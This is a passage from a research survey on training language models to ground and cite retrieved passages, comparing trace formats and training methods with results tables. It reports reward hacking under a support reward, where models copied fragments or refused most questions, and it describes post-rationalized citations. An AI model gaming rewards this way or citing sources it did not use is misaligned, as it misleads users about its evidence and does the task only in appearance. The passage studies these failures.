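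The main test used FaithEval, where the passages contradict known facts and an answer counts as correct if it matches the passage. The trained Llama 3 8B scored 92.8%, against 80.2% for the best rival method. Copying may not account for the whole lead, because the training data included 241 examples from FaithEval, though not the ones in the test. Where a reference answer was available, Long and colleagues also appended it to the preferred response and appended wrong answers to other copied responses, so the training taught the model which answers were right. On ConFiQA, the model's lead was smaller, at 5 to 9 points over rivals that, like it, had not trained on that benchmark.

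A high score on FaithEval also means that the model repeats its sources' mistakes. Strict copying can also make the text less fluent. Long and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. For Mistral 7B, the reordered sentences averaged a perplexity of 47, and the revised drafts averaged 21.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that models learn to copy even when nobody intends it. They used a common reward for this kind of training, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fell within exact matches of five words or more. In one collection with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, but only 1.9% of the copied ones. Let s_w and s_c be the rates of support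 for written and copied sentences, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then:

R = s_w + ρ(s_c − s_w)

The human labels give s_w = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981. At these rates, an answer with a quarter of its sentences copied would receive an average reward of 0.904, and one copied entirely would receive 0.981. The model can raise its reward by copying more, without making the sentences it writes itself more reliable.

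Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward using the method behind DeepSeek-R1, which compares each answer with others to the same question. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ambiguous factual questions. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response.

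| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Questions refused | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2 |

All three versions earned more reward than the original model but gave fewer correct answers. Under the plain support reward, the model learned to return a short copied fragment. With a penalty for copying, it refused to answer most questions or wrote sentences so empty that they needed no evidence.

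Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and it adds information beyond the question. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from good sentences around it. Across four models and five question sets, the unsupported share of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%. The number of supported sentences they wrote per answer rose by 46%, and exact match stayed within a point of the original.

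This is good evidence that a model can write sentences the passages support without copying them, but it has limits. The test for copying compares strings, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The trained models also refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. Because the checker compares each sentence with all the retrieved passages together, the experiments don't measure whether a model can cite the right passage.

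### Guarantees and limits of quotation

When ordinary software has matched a quotation exactly to the source, a reader can be sure the words are there without trusting the model. A long copied sentence is also fairly good evidence that the model used the passage, because the model is unlikely to produce the same words by chance, though it may have memorised a well-known text in training. But this is evidence only of where the wording came from. The model may still be post-rationalizing, by copying a sentence that matches an answer it already remembers.

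Copying text exactly also doesn't ensure that the model has chosen the right text. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system for more than 100,000 research papers that returns only extracted text, and calls the approach "hallucination-free". A small model trained for the task did better overall than a general language model at finding the text that annotators had marked as relevant. But about a third of the words the small model extracted were not in the marked text, and it missed more than half of the marked words.

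An exact quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context. Suppose passage [3] contains the sentence "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1923." In an answer about Ada Venn's bridge, that sentence would be false, because passage [3] is about a different town. An entailment model that compares the sentence with passage [3] will still accept it. Menick and colleagues raised the related problem of selective quotation, where a study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They suggested having a second model look for quotations against the claim.

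Some true claims may have no sentence to quote in their support. Menick and colleagues gave the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. It follows from a list of every president's occupations, but a short quotation cannot establish it. Statistics can have the same problem. To support the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles on plants contain the word "foam", someone has to go through the articles and count.

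Claims that combine passages, such as Venn's age when her bridge opened, are a more ordinary case. GopherCite could have stated her age, but it could support the claim with only one quotation, so a rater who followed the instructions would have marked it unsupported. FRONT and Attribute First can quote both passages, but they leave out the argument that connects them, which a model cannot copy because neither passage contains it.

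## Choosing the form of the reasoning

To answer the Harlow Bridge question, a model has to write more than quotations before it answers, and a designer has to choose what that writing should contain. Free-form reasoning can make citations worse. In *Improving Attributed Long-form Question Answering with Intent Awareness*, Zhao, Naik and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write long cited reports on scientific questions from a fixed set of retrieved snippets. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lowered citation precision from 93.2 to 83.3 and recall from 82.4 to 76.1. Asking instead for short notes on the purpose of each paragraph and citation raised precision to 95.7 and recall to 86.1.

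Other designs also specify what the trace should contain. It can be a list of steps, extracts or notes, a plan made of questions, or a map from claims to passages.

### A list of steps

Ji and colleagues modelled their trace on how a person might write a cited answer. Their prompt contains one worked example with the steps written out, followed by the new question and its passages. The steps are:

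1. Decide which passages are relevant to the question.
2. For each relevant passage, write a statement that helps answer the question, and cite the passage.
3. If two statements entail each other, keep one and give it the citations of both.
4. Put the remaining statements in order and join them into an answer.

For the Harlow Bridge question, a trace that follows these steps would read:

> Passages [1] and [2] are relevant, but passage [3] describes a different bridge. The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. Its designer, Ada Venn, was born in 1881 [2]. Neither statement entails the other, so both stay, in this order.

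The trace doesn't include Venn's age because no step combines facts from different passages. Each statement comes from one passage, and the merging step only removes duplicates. A capable model might do the subtraction anyway, but none of the steps requires it. This method suits questions whose answers are collections of separate facts. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the question is when the US broke away from England, and the answer lists several dates from different passages.

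The prompt helped on questions like these. The table gives scores for LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the six models Ji and colleagues tested, when it had the full text of three passages.

| Question set | Recall, ordinary prompt | Recall, with steps | Precision, ordinary prompt | Precision, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 62.7 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| "How" and "why" questions | 46.5 | 51.1 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
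| Questions with a list of answers | 17.8 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 24.0 |

Answer correctness on the ambiguous questions also rose, from 39.4 to 43.9. The weakest model, LLaMA-13B, gained 7 points in recall on those questions but lost 1.5 in precision.

These scores include a repair step, in which the model tries to add a citation to any sentence that lacks one. Ji and colleagues tested the steps and the repair separately on the ambiguous questions. The steps alone gave LLaMA-2-70B a recall of 69.1 and a precision of 67.9, so they account for most of the gain. Repair alone made little difference. Repair also had odd side effects. One answer had broken off at "Therefore, the answer is that", and the model completed the sentence with a claim about the number of state parks in Virginia, then cited three passages for it. When a model had declined to answer, it tended to cite every passage in support of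 the refusal.

The wording of the steps matters too. Ji and colleagues wrote five descriptions of the same process and got quite different scores on every measure, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the process itself.

It is also unclear how much reasoning the models wrote. In Ji and colleagues' diagram, the worked example includes the reasoning steps, but the prompt for the new question goes straight to "Answer:", and the output is just a cited answer. If the real prompts had this layout, the models may have improved by reading an example of the reasoning without writing any themselves.

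A newer step list, in *SAFE* (2026), has a place for the subtraction. Each step either takes one fact from one passage, which it must name, or performs one comparison, calculation or inference on the earlier steps without going back to the passages. The model labels every step with its type:

> According to passage [1], the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. (Attribution)
> According to passage [2], the designer of that bridge, Ada Venn, was born in 1881. (Attribution)
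> 1932 minus 1881 is 51. (Logical)
> Without her birthday and the date of the opening, Venn could have been 50 or 51. (Logical)

This trace includes the argument that copying leaves out. Each step does only one thing, so a reader can also find exactly where a trace goes wrong. If the model had taken 1923 from passage [3], the mistake would be visible in the first line.

### Extracts and notes

Instead of working through steps, the model can first gather what it needs from the passages. Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, compared three such traces. In a span trace, the model copies the useful phrases from each passage. In a sentence trace, it writes what each useful passage contributes to the answer. In a passage trace, it only lists the numbers of the relevant passages. A sentence trace for the Harlow Bridge would be:

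> From passage [1], we know that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. From passage [2], we know that its designer, Ada Venn, was born in 1881. Thus, the final answer is:

Berchansky and colleagues combined each trace with three ways of citing. The model could mark copied spans inside a sentence, cite passages after each sentence, or cite them all together for the whole answer. They tested GPT-4 with examples in the prompt and fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XXL. Most of the tests used QuoteSum, a collection of human answers that combine copied spans with the writer's own words. The smaller models also answered questions from MS MARCO, which pairs each Bing query with ten passages.

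The table compares citation quality without a trace and with the trace that matches the citation method, such as a span trace for span citations. The score averages several measures, including how well the cited passages support the answer and how similar the citations are to those in a reference answer.

| Model and question set | Span citations | Sentence citations | Passage citations |
|---|---|---|---|
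| GPT-4, QuoteSum | 77.8 → 81.9 | 75.8 → 79.1 | 68.3 → 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B, QuoteSum | 83.0 → 82.2 | 72.7 → 73.4 | 66.4 → 66.1 |
| Flan-T5 XXL, QuoteSum | 84.7 → 84.1 | 71.4 → 79.7 | 64.3 → 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 68.4 → 74.8 | 66.1 → 69.1 | 66.0 → 69.1 |
| Flan-T5 XXL, MS MARCO | 74.3 → 74.7 | 67.7 → 69.0 | 68.5 → 70.0 |

GPT-4 did best on span and sentence citations when the reasoning trace matched the citation type. All three traces lowered its score on passage citations. Berchansky and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps less when citations are so coarse.

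GPT-4's span citations show a trade-off that the average obscures. With a span trace, the share of marked spans that appeared in the named passage rose from 81% to 90%, but citation F1, ALCE's measure of support, rose only from 77.1 to 78.8. A sentence trace raised F1 to 84.8 but lowered the share of exact spans to 70%. The span trace therefore mainly made copying more accurate, and the larger gain in support came from having the model put the evidence into sentences.

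Fine-tuning gave mixed results. On MS MARCO, the matching trace helped both small models with every type of citation. On QuoteSum, Flan-T5 gained eight points for sentence citations but lost three for passage citations, and Mistral hardly changed overall. Mistral's support F1 for span citations fell from 87.0 to 74.6, although its answers became more like the reference answers. Berchansky and colleagues attribute much of the difference to QuoteSum's more complex answers. If they are right, this is discouraging, because reasoning ought to help most with complex answers.

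Like lists of quotations, these traces leave out the subtraction. Two later designs combine extracts with reasoning. In *REFACT* (2026), the model restates a supporting fact between numbered markers when its reasoning needs it. A sentence may not end with the restated fact, so the model has to continue by using it, for example "the bridge opened in 1932 and Venn was born in 1881, so she was 50 or 51". *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has the model reason about how the passages lead to an answer, then write an extract, and then answer. The model can therefore work out which Harlow Bridge the question is about before it selects any evidence. The prompt also lets the model answer from its own knowledge if the passages don't help, and that permission would have to be removed for a model that cites its sources.

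Notes can also include a judgement on each passage. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models to give every passage one of three verdicts, to state a key fact from each useful one, and then to classify how the passages relate to one another. For example, they may complement each other, disagree, or include outdated information. For the Harlow Bridge, the notes would be:

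- Passage [1] partially supports an answer. The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932.
- Passage [2] partially supports an answer. Its designer, Ada Venn, was born in 1881.
- Passage [3] is irrelevant.
- The useful passages complement each other.

Mishra and colleagues included the verdict "partially supports" because models that can only label a passage useful or useless tend to refuse when no single passage settles the question. The last line would also help keep a model from seeing 1932 and 1923 as a disagreement between sources.

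Mishra and colleagues tested whether the notes themselves help by training two models on the same questions with only the answers. With a short prompt, the models trained on notes did better on every measure, most of all in refusing only when they should. These models had 3–6% more training examples, which is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a separate test, giving trained models the correct notes improved every measure of grounding and citation, so mistakes in a model's own notes evidently carry over into its citations. The main drawback of notes is that they make outputs about ten times as long as answers alone. The experiments also don't show whether the fixed format matters, because they didn't include a model trained on the same judgements in another form.

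### A plan made of questions

A model can also plan an answer by listing the questions it will address. Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write one question for each sentence of its answer, then the answer itself with citations. For the Harlow Bridge, the output might be:

> When did the Harlow Bridge open? When was its designer born? How old was she when it opened?
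>
> The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. Its designer, Ada Venn, was born in 1881 [2]. She was 50 or 51 when it opened [1][2].

Fierro and colleagues started with 6,599 questions whose reference answers, taken from Wikipedia, had neither plans nor citations. To add the plans, they had other models generate many questions about each answer, and for each sentence kept the question that shared the most words with it. To add citations, they paired each sentence with the passage that an entailment model scored highest. This labelling suits sentences that rest on one passage, but it gives the model no examples of citing two passages together, which the last sentence about Venn requires.

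In a second version, Fierro and colleagues generated up to five questions for each passage and added them to the input, and the model made its plan by copying from these questions. Copying the plan has the same limitation as copying the evidence. The plan could include when the bridge opened and when Venn was born, but not how old she was, because neither passage alone answers that question.

The table compares the two versions with a model that received the same training without a plan. Human judges rated answers to 50 questions.

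| Plan | Cited sentences supported, automatic check | Cited sentences fully supported, human judges | Overlap with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 46.9% | 63.7 |
| Generated questions | 74.2% | 49.4% | 63.5 |
| Copied questions | 74.4% | 58.3% | 73.0 |

The two kinds of plan scored almost the same on the automatic check, but the human judges clearly preferred the citations of the model that copied its questions. That model had an advantage besides planning, because the questions added to the passages show what each one can answer. Its better citations did not come from copying the passages, since it reused the least of their text, while the model without a plan copied the longest stretches.

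An experiment with edited plans gives better evidence that planning itself matters. Fierro and colleagues deleted the generated questions that the passages could not answer, and had the model write its answer from the shortened plan. The share of supported sentences rose from 74.2% to 81.3%, and the overlap with the reference answer barely changed. Since deleting questions affected the answers, the model must have been following the plan at least in part.

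Citations were less well supported when they came from the plan instead of the answer. When the model cited passages after its questions, support fell to 61.5%. For the second version, which copied its questions from passages, Fierro and colleagues also tried inferring the citations from those passages, and support fell to 63.8%. One likely reason is that the answers strayed from the plan. Only about 80% of the copied questions were answered in their matching sentence, compared with 94% of the generated ones.

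On the ALCE questions, which were not in its training data, the model with generated plans cited more accurately than ChatGPT. Human judges found 88.1% of its cited sentences fully supported, against 76.5% for ChatGPT. But its answers were less correct, with an average score of 17.3 against ChatGPT's 24.4. Fierro and colleagues did not run their model without plans on these questions, so the better citations may come from training on cited answers rather than from the plans.

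The notes that Zhao and colleagues asked for are a more recent kind of plan. Before each paragraph, the model states the paragraph's purpose, such as comparing two findings, and explains how the paragraph will achieve it. Between each cited sentence and its citation, the model writes a note on why it is citing the source. Either kind of note alone gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost all of the improvement, with precision of about 95 and recall of about 86.

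The model writes a citation note after the sentence it belongs to, so the note may raise support scores just by helping the model find a source that fits what it has already written. That would be post-rationalization, so higher scores from these notes don't show that the model relied on its sources.

The notes don't help every model. On a test of writing related-work sections for research papers, the notes lowered the citation precision of OpenAI's o3 from 39.1 to 27.2. Zhao and colleagues read 20 of o3's claims from another test and found that nearly 60% added details from memory that weren't in the snippets.

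A model may not need to write the notes itself to benefit from them. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reports that Gemini had written with notes. Its citation precision was 93.6 when they kept the notes in the training data, 92.5 when they removed them, and 85.8 when they trained it on reports that Gemini had written without notes. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better example reports. But the prompt in these tests asked for notes even from the model trained with the notes removed, so it may have written some.

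### A map from claims to passages

A plan of questions lists the topics of an answer but doesn't link each claim to the passages that support it. In *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model records these links in a map, and a second model writes the answer from it.

The map is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). It has a node for the question, a node for each useful passage, and a node for each answer unit, which is a claim the answer will make, before it has its final wording. An edge from the question to a passage means that the passage is useful, and an edge from a passage to an answer unit means that it helps support that claim. Each answer unit also has a short description of how its passages support it. If the answer to the Harlow Bridge question also gave the year of the opening, the map would be:

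- Answer unit A1: the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. Edges: question → [1] → A1.
- Answer unit A2: Venn was 50 or 51 when it opened. Edges: question → [1] → A2 and question → [2] → A2. Description: passage [1] gives the year of the opening and passage [2] the year of her birth, but neither gives the exact date.

Passage [3] has no edges, so the second model never sees it.

Yan and colleagues argue that a model without a map faces too many possible assignments of passages to claims. With n passages, a claim can cite any non-empty set of them, of which there are 2^n − 1. For m claims, the number of possible assignments is:

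(2^n − 1)^m

With three passages, a claim can cite any one, any two or all three, which gives 7 possible combinations. Two claims therefore have 7 × 7 = 49 possible assignments, and three claims with five passages have 29,791. Once a first model has mapped the claims to passages, the second model has only one assignment to follow. The first model still had to select that assignment from the same possibilities, so the map only moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. It helps because a model determines what the passages support before writing any sentence that needs a citation.

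Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as both generator and validator to make the training data. The validator first checked whether a question's five passages could support any answer. If they could not, the correct output was an empty map with reasons. Otherwise the generator drew a map, and the validator checked every answer unit in it. Each of the unit's passages had to lie on a complete path from the question to the unit, and together the passages had to support the unit's claim. After discarding the units that failed, Yan and colleagues had 7,800 examples for training the map model. The generator then wrote answers from the good maps, with one sentence for each answer unit and the citations the map specified. The validator passed 2,300 of these answers, which were used to train the answer model. Using the same model in both roles is a weakness, because GPT-5.5 may miss the kinds of mistakes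 it makes itself.

The map appears to do more than filter out poor passages. In an ablation, Yan and colleagues kept the passages the map had selected but removed the map itself. On ambiguous factual questions, the Trust-Score of a small answer model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fell from 69.91 to 52.60. Removing only the descriptions lowered it to 65.54. The larger drop may overstate the map's value if the answer model was trained on maps and then tested without one.

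The descriptions are the part of the map closest to an argument. But the prompt for writing answers presents them only as hints about why the passages were chosen, and tells the model to take its facts from the passages. The answer model would therefore have to repeat the subtraction to state Venn's age.

The map model can also work with commercial models that its designers cannot train. The table shows how GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed alone and when they wrote from maps produced by a trained Qwen3.5-9B. ExpertQA is a set of questions written by experts in various fields.

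| Question set and model | Answer correctness | Correct refusal | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions, GPT-5.5 | 66.18 | 61.54 | 70.69 |
| Ambiguous questions, GPT-5.5 with map | 61.41 | 70.09 | 92.32 |
| Ambiguous questions, Claude | 70.46 | 64.56 | 73.22 |
| Ambiguous questions, Claude with map | 65.29 | 70.09 | 94.48 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-5.5 | 46.74 | 54.46 | 49.78 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-5.5 with map | 32.88 | 71.74 | 89.15 |
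| ExpertQA, Claude | 47.66 | 64.54 | 53.80 |
| ExpertQA, Claude with map | 36.70 | 71.74 | 90.86 |

The map greatly improved citations and also kept answers closer to the evidence. Yan and colleagues split the answers to the ambiguous questions into single facts and checked each fact against all five retrieved passages. The share of facts that the passages did not support fell from 38.00% to 7.21% for GPT-5.5 and from 40.85% to 5.77% for Claude.

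However, using the map reduced answer correctness in all four comparisons. GPT-5.5's correctness fell by almost 14 points on ExpertQA, although its Trust-Score rose by 14 because the other two parts of the score improved so much. On average, the map lost evidence that the answer needed in 15.42% of cases, and an answer model that sees only the selected passages can't recover it. The map also largely determines whether the system answers, which would explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude had identical refusal scores when they used it.

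The trained map model appears to be too cautious. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draw the maps for a Qwen 2.5 7B answer model instead, correctness on ExpertQA rose from 33.14 to 37.54, but citation quality fell from 80.04 to 64.08 and correct refusal from 71.61 to 45.08. A designer can therefore choose between a map model that omits too much and one that includes too much.

Improving the map model also helps more than improving the answer model. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B in both roles, the Trust-Score on "how" and "why" questions was 33.07. Replacing only the map model with the trained 9B model raised it to 44.38, and then replacing the answer model with a 7B model added 4.32 points.

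A tidy map can still produce a flawed answer. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the question is who died in the book *Into Thin Air*, which is about the 1996 Mount Everest disaster. One answer unit is the death of the guide Anatoli Boukreev on a different mountain in 1997. No unit mentions Rob Hall, although passage [5] lists him among the dead. The final answer also describes Boukreev as a guide on the 1996 expedition, a detail from passage [2], but cites only passage [1].

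The validator might have caught some of these errors, but it runs only on the training data. *FindLink* (2026), which assesses possible connections between scientific findings, has a program check a similar plan before the model answers. The program checks that the plan is well formed and that every reference leads to a real source, then gives the model feedback. The program does not test whether the source entails the claim, so it would have accepted the unit about Boukreev.

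### What speaks for each form

These studies used different models, questions and scores, and none compared all four forms, so their gains cannot be used to rank the forms. It is better to choose a form by what it lets a model record and what a reader or program can then check.

Some questions need little reasoning. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested a brief reasoning step in prompts that required the model to cite evidence. The step improved answers most consistently on questions that combine two facts. On questions that need only one, several models were already near the maximum score, and the results were mixed. The experiment measured answer accuracy, not citation quality, but it supports reserving longer traces for questions like the one about Venn's age.

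For such questions, the typed steps of *SAFE* have the clearest advantage, because the trace contains the inference as well as the evidence behind it. A step list can also work through prompting alone, so it is easy to try, although the results of Ji and colleagues suggest testing more than one wording.

Extracts are the best choice when readers want to see the source's own words. The span trace also made GPT-4's quotations more accurate. If the answer will cite whole passages, the results of Berchansky and colleagues give little reason to add extracts. Verdicts on each passage are more useful when sources may conflict or when the model needs to detect that it should refuse.

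A plan of questions is the easiest form to edit because a person or a program can delete a question before the model writes anything. Fierro and colleagues showed that doing this improves the citations. Stated purposes can also help readers. In a study of 20 people by Zhao and colleagues, those who saw the notes were more confident that they knew what they would learn from a cited paper, rating their confidence 4.46 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 without the notes. But questions and purposes contain no claims, so checking them does little to show whether the answer will be right.

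The map makes the most sense where an unsupported claim does more harm than a missing one, as in a medical reference work. It is the only one of the four forms that restricts what the writing model can see, so a model that never received passage [3] cannot have taken 1923 from it. The writing model may still use facts from its training, and so may the model that draws the map. If the map-drawing model learned in training that Venn was 51, it can enter "51" as an answer unit and link it to [1] and [2], and the writing model will cite both passages as instructed.

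## Getting reasoning traces to train on

A designer can put one worked example of a reasoning trace in a prompt, but training a model to write such traces takes thousands. Ordinary question sets don't contain traces, so a person or a model has to write them, and the designer has to decide which ones to keep. The easiest test is whether a trace ends in the right answer, but a model that has memorized the answer can pass it without using the passages.

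### What fitting the answer rewards

Many question sets have reference answers but no reference citations. For such a set, x is still the question with its numbered passages, but y is the answer without citations, and the trace z includes the passage numbers the model cites. As before, p(y | x) is a sum over all possible traces. Each trace contributes its prior, p(z | x), multiplied by its answer likelihood, p(y | x, z), which is the probability of the answer after that trace. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the logarithm of this sum. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which the logarithm rises fastest:

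∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) · ∇ log [p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)]

Each trace counts in proportion to its posterior weight, p(z | x, y), which is the share of the answer's total probability that comes through that trace:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

Suppose a model can write three traces for the Harlow Bridge question, where the reference answer is "50 or 51". The probabilities are invented.

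- Trace A recalls the answer from training and cites passage [3], which is about a different bridge.
- Trace B takes the years from passages [1] and [2], subtracts, allows for the birthday, and cites both passages.
- Trace C misreads the passages, takes 1923 from [3], and cites [2][3]. It points to 41 or 42, so the model rarely gives the reference answer after it.

| Trace | Prior | Answer likelihood | Product | Posterior weight | Weight after entailment filter |
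|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.55, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior weights. Trace A gets the largest weight even though it ignores the passages and cites the wrong one. Trace B leads to the answer more reliably, but the model initially writes A more often.

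With more training, B could overtake A. It would do so in the second round, by 0.52 to 0.48, if the posterior weights became the new priors and the likelihoods stayed the same. But training also raises the likelihood of the right answer after A, which reduces B's advantage. B has no advantage on a question where memory is as reliable as reading.

An entailment filter keeps a trace only if the cited passages together establish the answer. Traces A and C fail this test, and only trace B passes.

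The filter is less effective when the model remembers the answer and also cites the right passages. Suppose A's prior of 0.5 splits into 0.3 for the version that cites [3] and 0.2 for a version that cites [1][2]. The second version passes the filter with a product of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, compared with 0.24 for B, so a third of the credit goes to a trace that never used the passages.

### Traces from people and stronger models

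People can write reasoning traces, but good ones are expensive. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes cost as an obstacle even to collecting cited answers, which take less work to produce than answers with reasoning.

Paying for human explanations doesn't guarantee quality either. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined explanations that crowdworkers had written for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One sentence about rivers and valleys appeared more than 400 times, and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. When 20 people ranked explanations of correct answers, they were 74% more likely to prefer those from the STaR-trained model to the human ones. The researchers took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to collect, not as evidence that the model reasoned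 as well as a person.

A stronger model can write traces faster, but the weaker model then trains on its mistakes. Designers therefore add checks, such as CAGE's validator. For FRONT, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgements of citations and used it to discard poorly supported answers from ChatGPT.

Training on traces from a stronger model helps somewhat. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *INSTRUCTRAG*, trained Llama 3 8B on traces written by either the same model or the 70B version. The 70B model's traces raised accuracy from 66.2 to 67.0 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 47.6 to 49.1 on ASQA, the ambiguous factual questions in the ALCE benchmark.

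### Sampling traces and filtering them

A model can also write its own traces. STaR, the method of Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a model that has seen only a few examples of reasoning, ten in the case of CommonsenseQA:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the traces that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt marks the correct option, and the model writes a new trace. If the trace ends in that option, the program keeps it but removes the hint from the training example.
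4. The designer fine-tunes the original model on all the kept traces, then repeats the process with the improved model.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. Without it, the model learns nothing from questions it cannot answer.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no rationalization, and 72.5% with STaR and rationalization. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Rationalization added little on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where GPT-J's corresponding scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%.

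Filtering by the final answer keeps some traces with bad reasoning, especially when a guess is often right. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is correct 20% of the time. One kept trace contained only the claim that the answer must be a place to gain knowledge other than school or text, followed by the answer "meeting". More random sampling produced more correct answers, but also more correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to remove bad reasoning when guessing often works.

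For a model that must cite its sources, recalling answers from memory is a bigger problem than guessing them. The answer "50 or 51" is hard to guess, but a model may have learned it in training, so the filter has to check the citations as well as the answer.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, used such a filter in START, a method that trains on cited answers without reasoning traces. A weak model rarely produces a well-cited answer, so they first built easy examples by starting from the answer. The model answered a question from memory, split its answer into claims, grouped the claims at random, and wrote a document containing the claims in each group. They therefore knew which document to cite for each claim. Documents from other questions served as distractors.

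After this preparation, the model wrote several cited answers to each question. START kept an answer only if the entailment model classified every sentence as supported by its citations. It then chose the best remaining answer by how much of the reference answer it covered and how little the distractors affected it. START also paired poorer answers with better ones to form preference pairs. The table shows citation F1 for Llama 2 13B.

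| Stage | Ambiguous factual questions | "How" and "why" questions | Multi-step yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 38.9 | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| After the synthetic examples | 23.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| After one round of filtering | 72.0 | 48.9 | 46.4 |
| After three rounds | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

The model cited worse after training on the synthetic examples alone than it did with a prompt, so the improvement came from the filtered answers and preference pairs. Some of that improvement may be specific to the metric, because Huang, Feng and colleagues used the same entailment model to select answers and to score the results. Correctness on the "how" and "why" questions fell from 11.9 to 9.6 during training, although it rose on the other two sets.

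The synthetic documents also make answering from memory look more reliable than it is. The model could already produce every claim before the documents were written, so it could give the answer without using them. The documents would still entail that answer, so the filter can't detect when this happens.

Sampling takes more compute when good traces are rare. In the Harlow Bridge example, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.55, so it needs about 1.8 attempts on average. With the entailment filter, only trace B counts, and its probability is 0.24, so the average rises to 4.2. The filter may also reject good traces, since automatic judges are strict about claims that combine passages. Questions like the Harlow Bridge one could then disappear from the training set, leaving mostly claims that a model could have copied.

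### Latent-variable training

STaR gives little weight to difficult questions. Phan and colleagues show that it approximately maximizes the probability of a right answer instead of its logarithm, so each question's influence is multiplied by p(y | x). A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would under the logarithm.

Their own method, TRICE, follows the gradient of the logarithm more closely. It stores one trace for each training question. At each step, the model writes a new trace without seeing the answer, and the new trace replaces the stored one if it reaches the correct answer. Otherwise the stored trace remains, so a hard question stays in training after a failed attempt. Training then makes the correct stored traces more probable. A refinement also makes failed traces less probable, which reduces random variation in the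 gradient.

Over many steps, the stored traces approach the posterior weights. The same method can handle cases where the trace doesn't determine the answer. The new trace z′ then replaces the stored trace z with probability:

min(1, p(y | x, z′) / p(y | x, z))

In the three-trace example, B always replaces a stored A, but A replaces a stored B with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Because the model proposes A more often, the stored trace will be A about 55% of the time and B about 44%. Sampling more accurately doesn't solve the problem with citations, because the posterior itself assigns a higher probability to the trace that ignored the passages.

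Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M by learning a set of vectors placed before the prompt, without changing the model's weights. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Human-written traces | Not tested | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Sample four traces, keep the correct ones | 64.6% | 77.9% |
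| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

On GSM8K, training on the model's own traces worked better than training on human-written ones, except when STaR generated the traces. Phan and colleagues suspect that a model that imitates human solutions learns more about their style than their substance. Simple sampling did better than TRICE on GSM8K, so the more elaborate method isn't always worth using.

These scores measure only the answers. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning, but they found correct answers with bad traces. On a question that gave loquats as the cheapest fruit, the model wrote that apples cost less than loquats but still chose the correct option. Such cases were much less common on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number.

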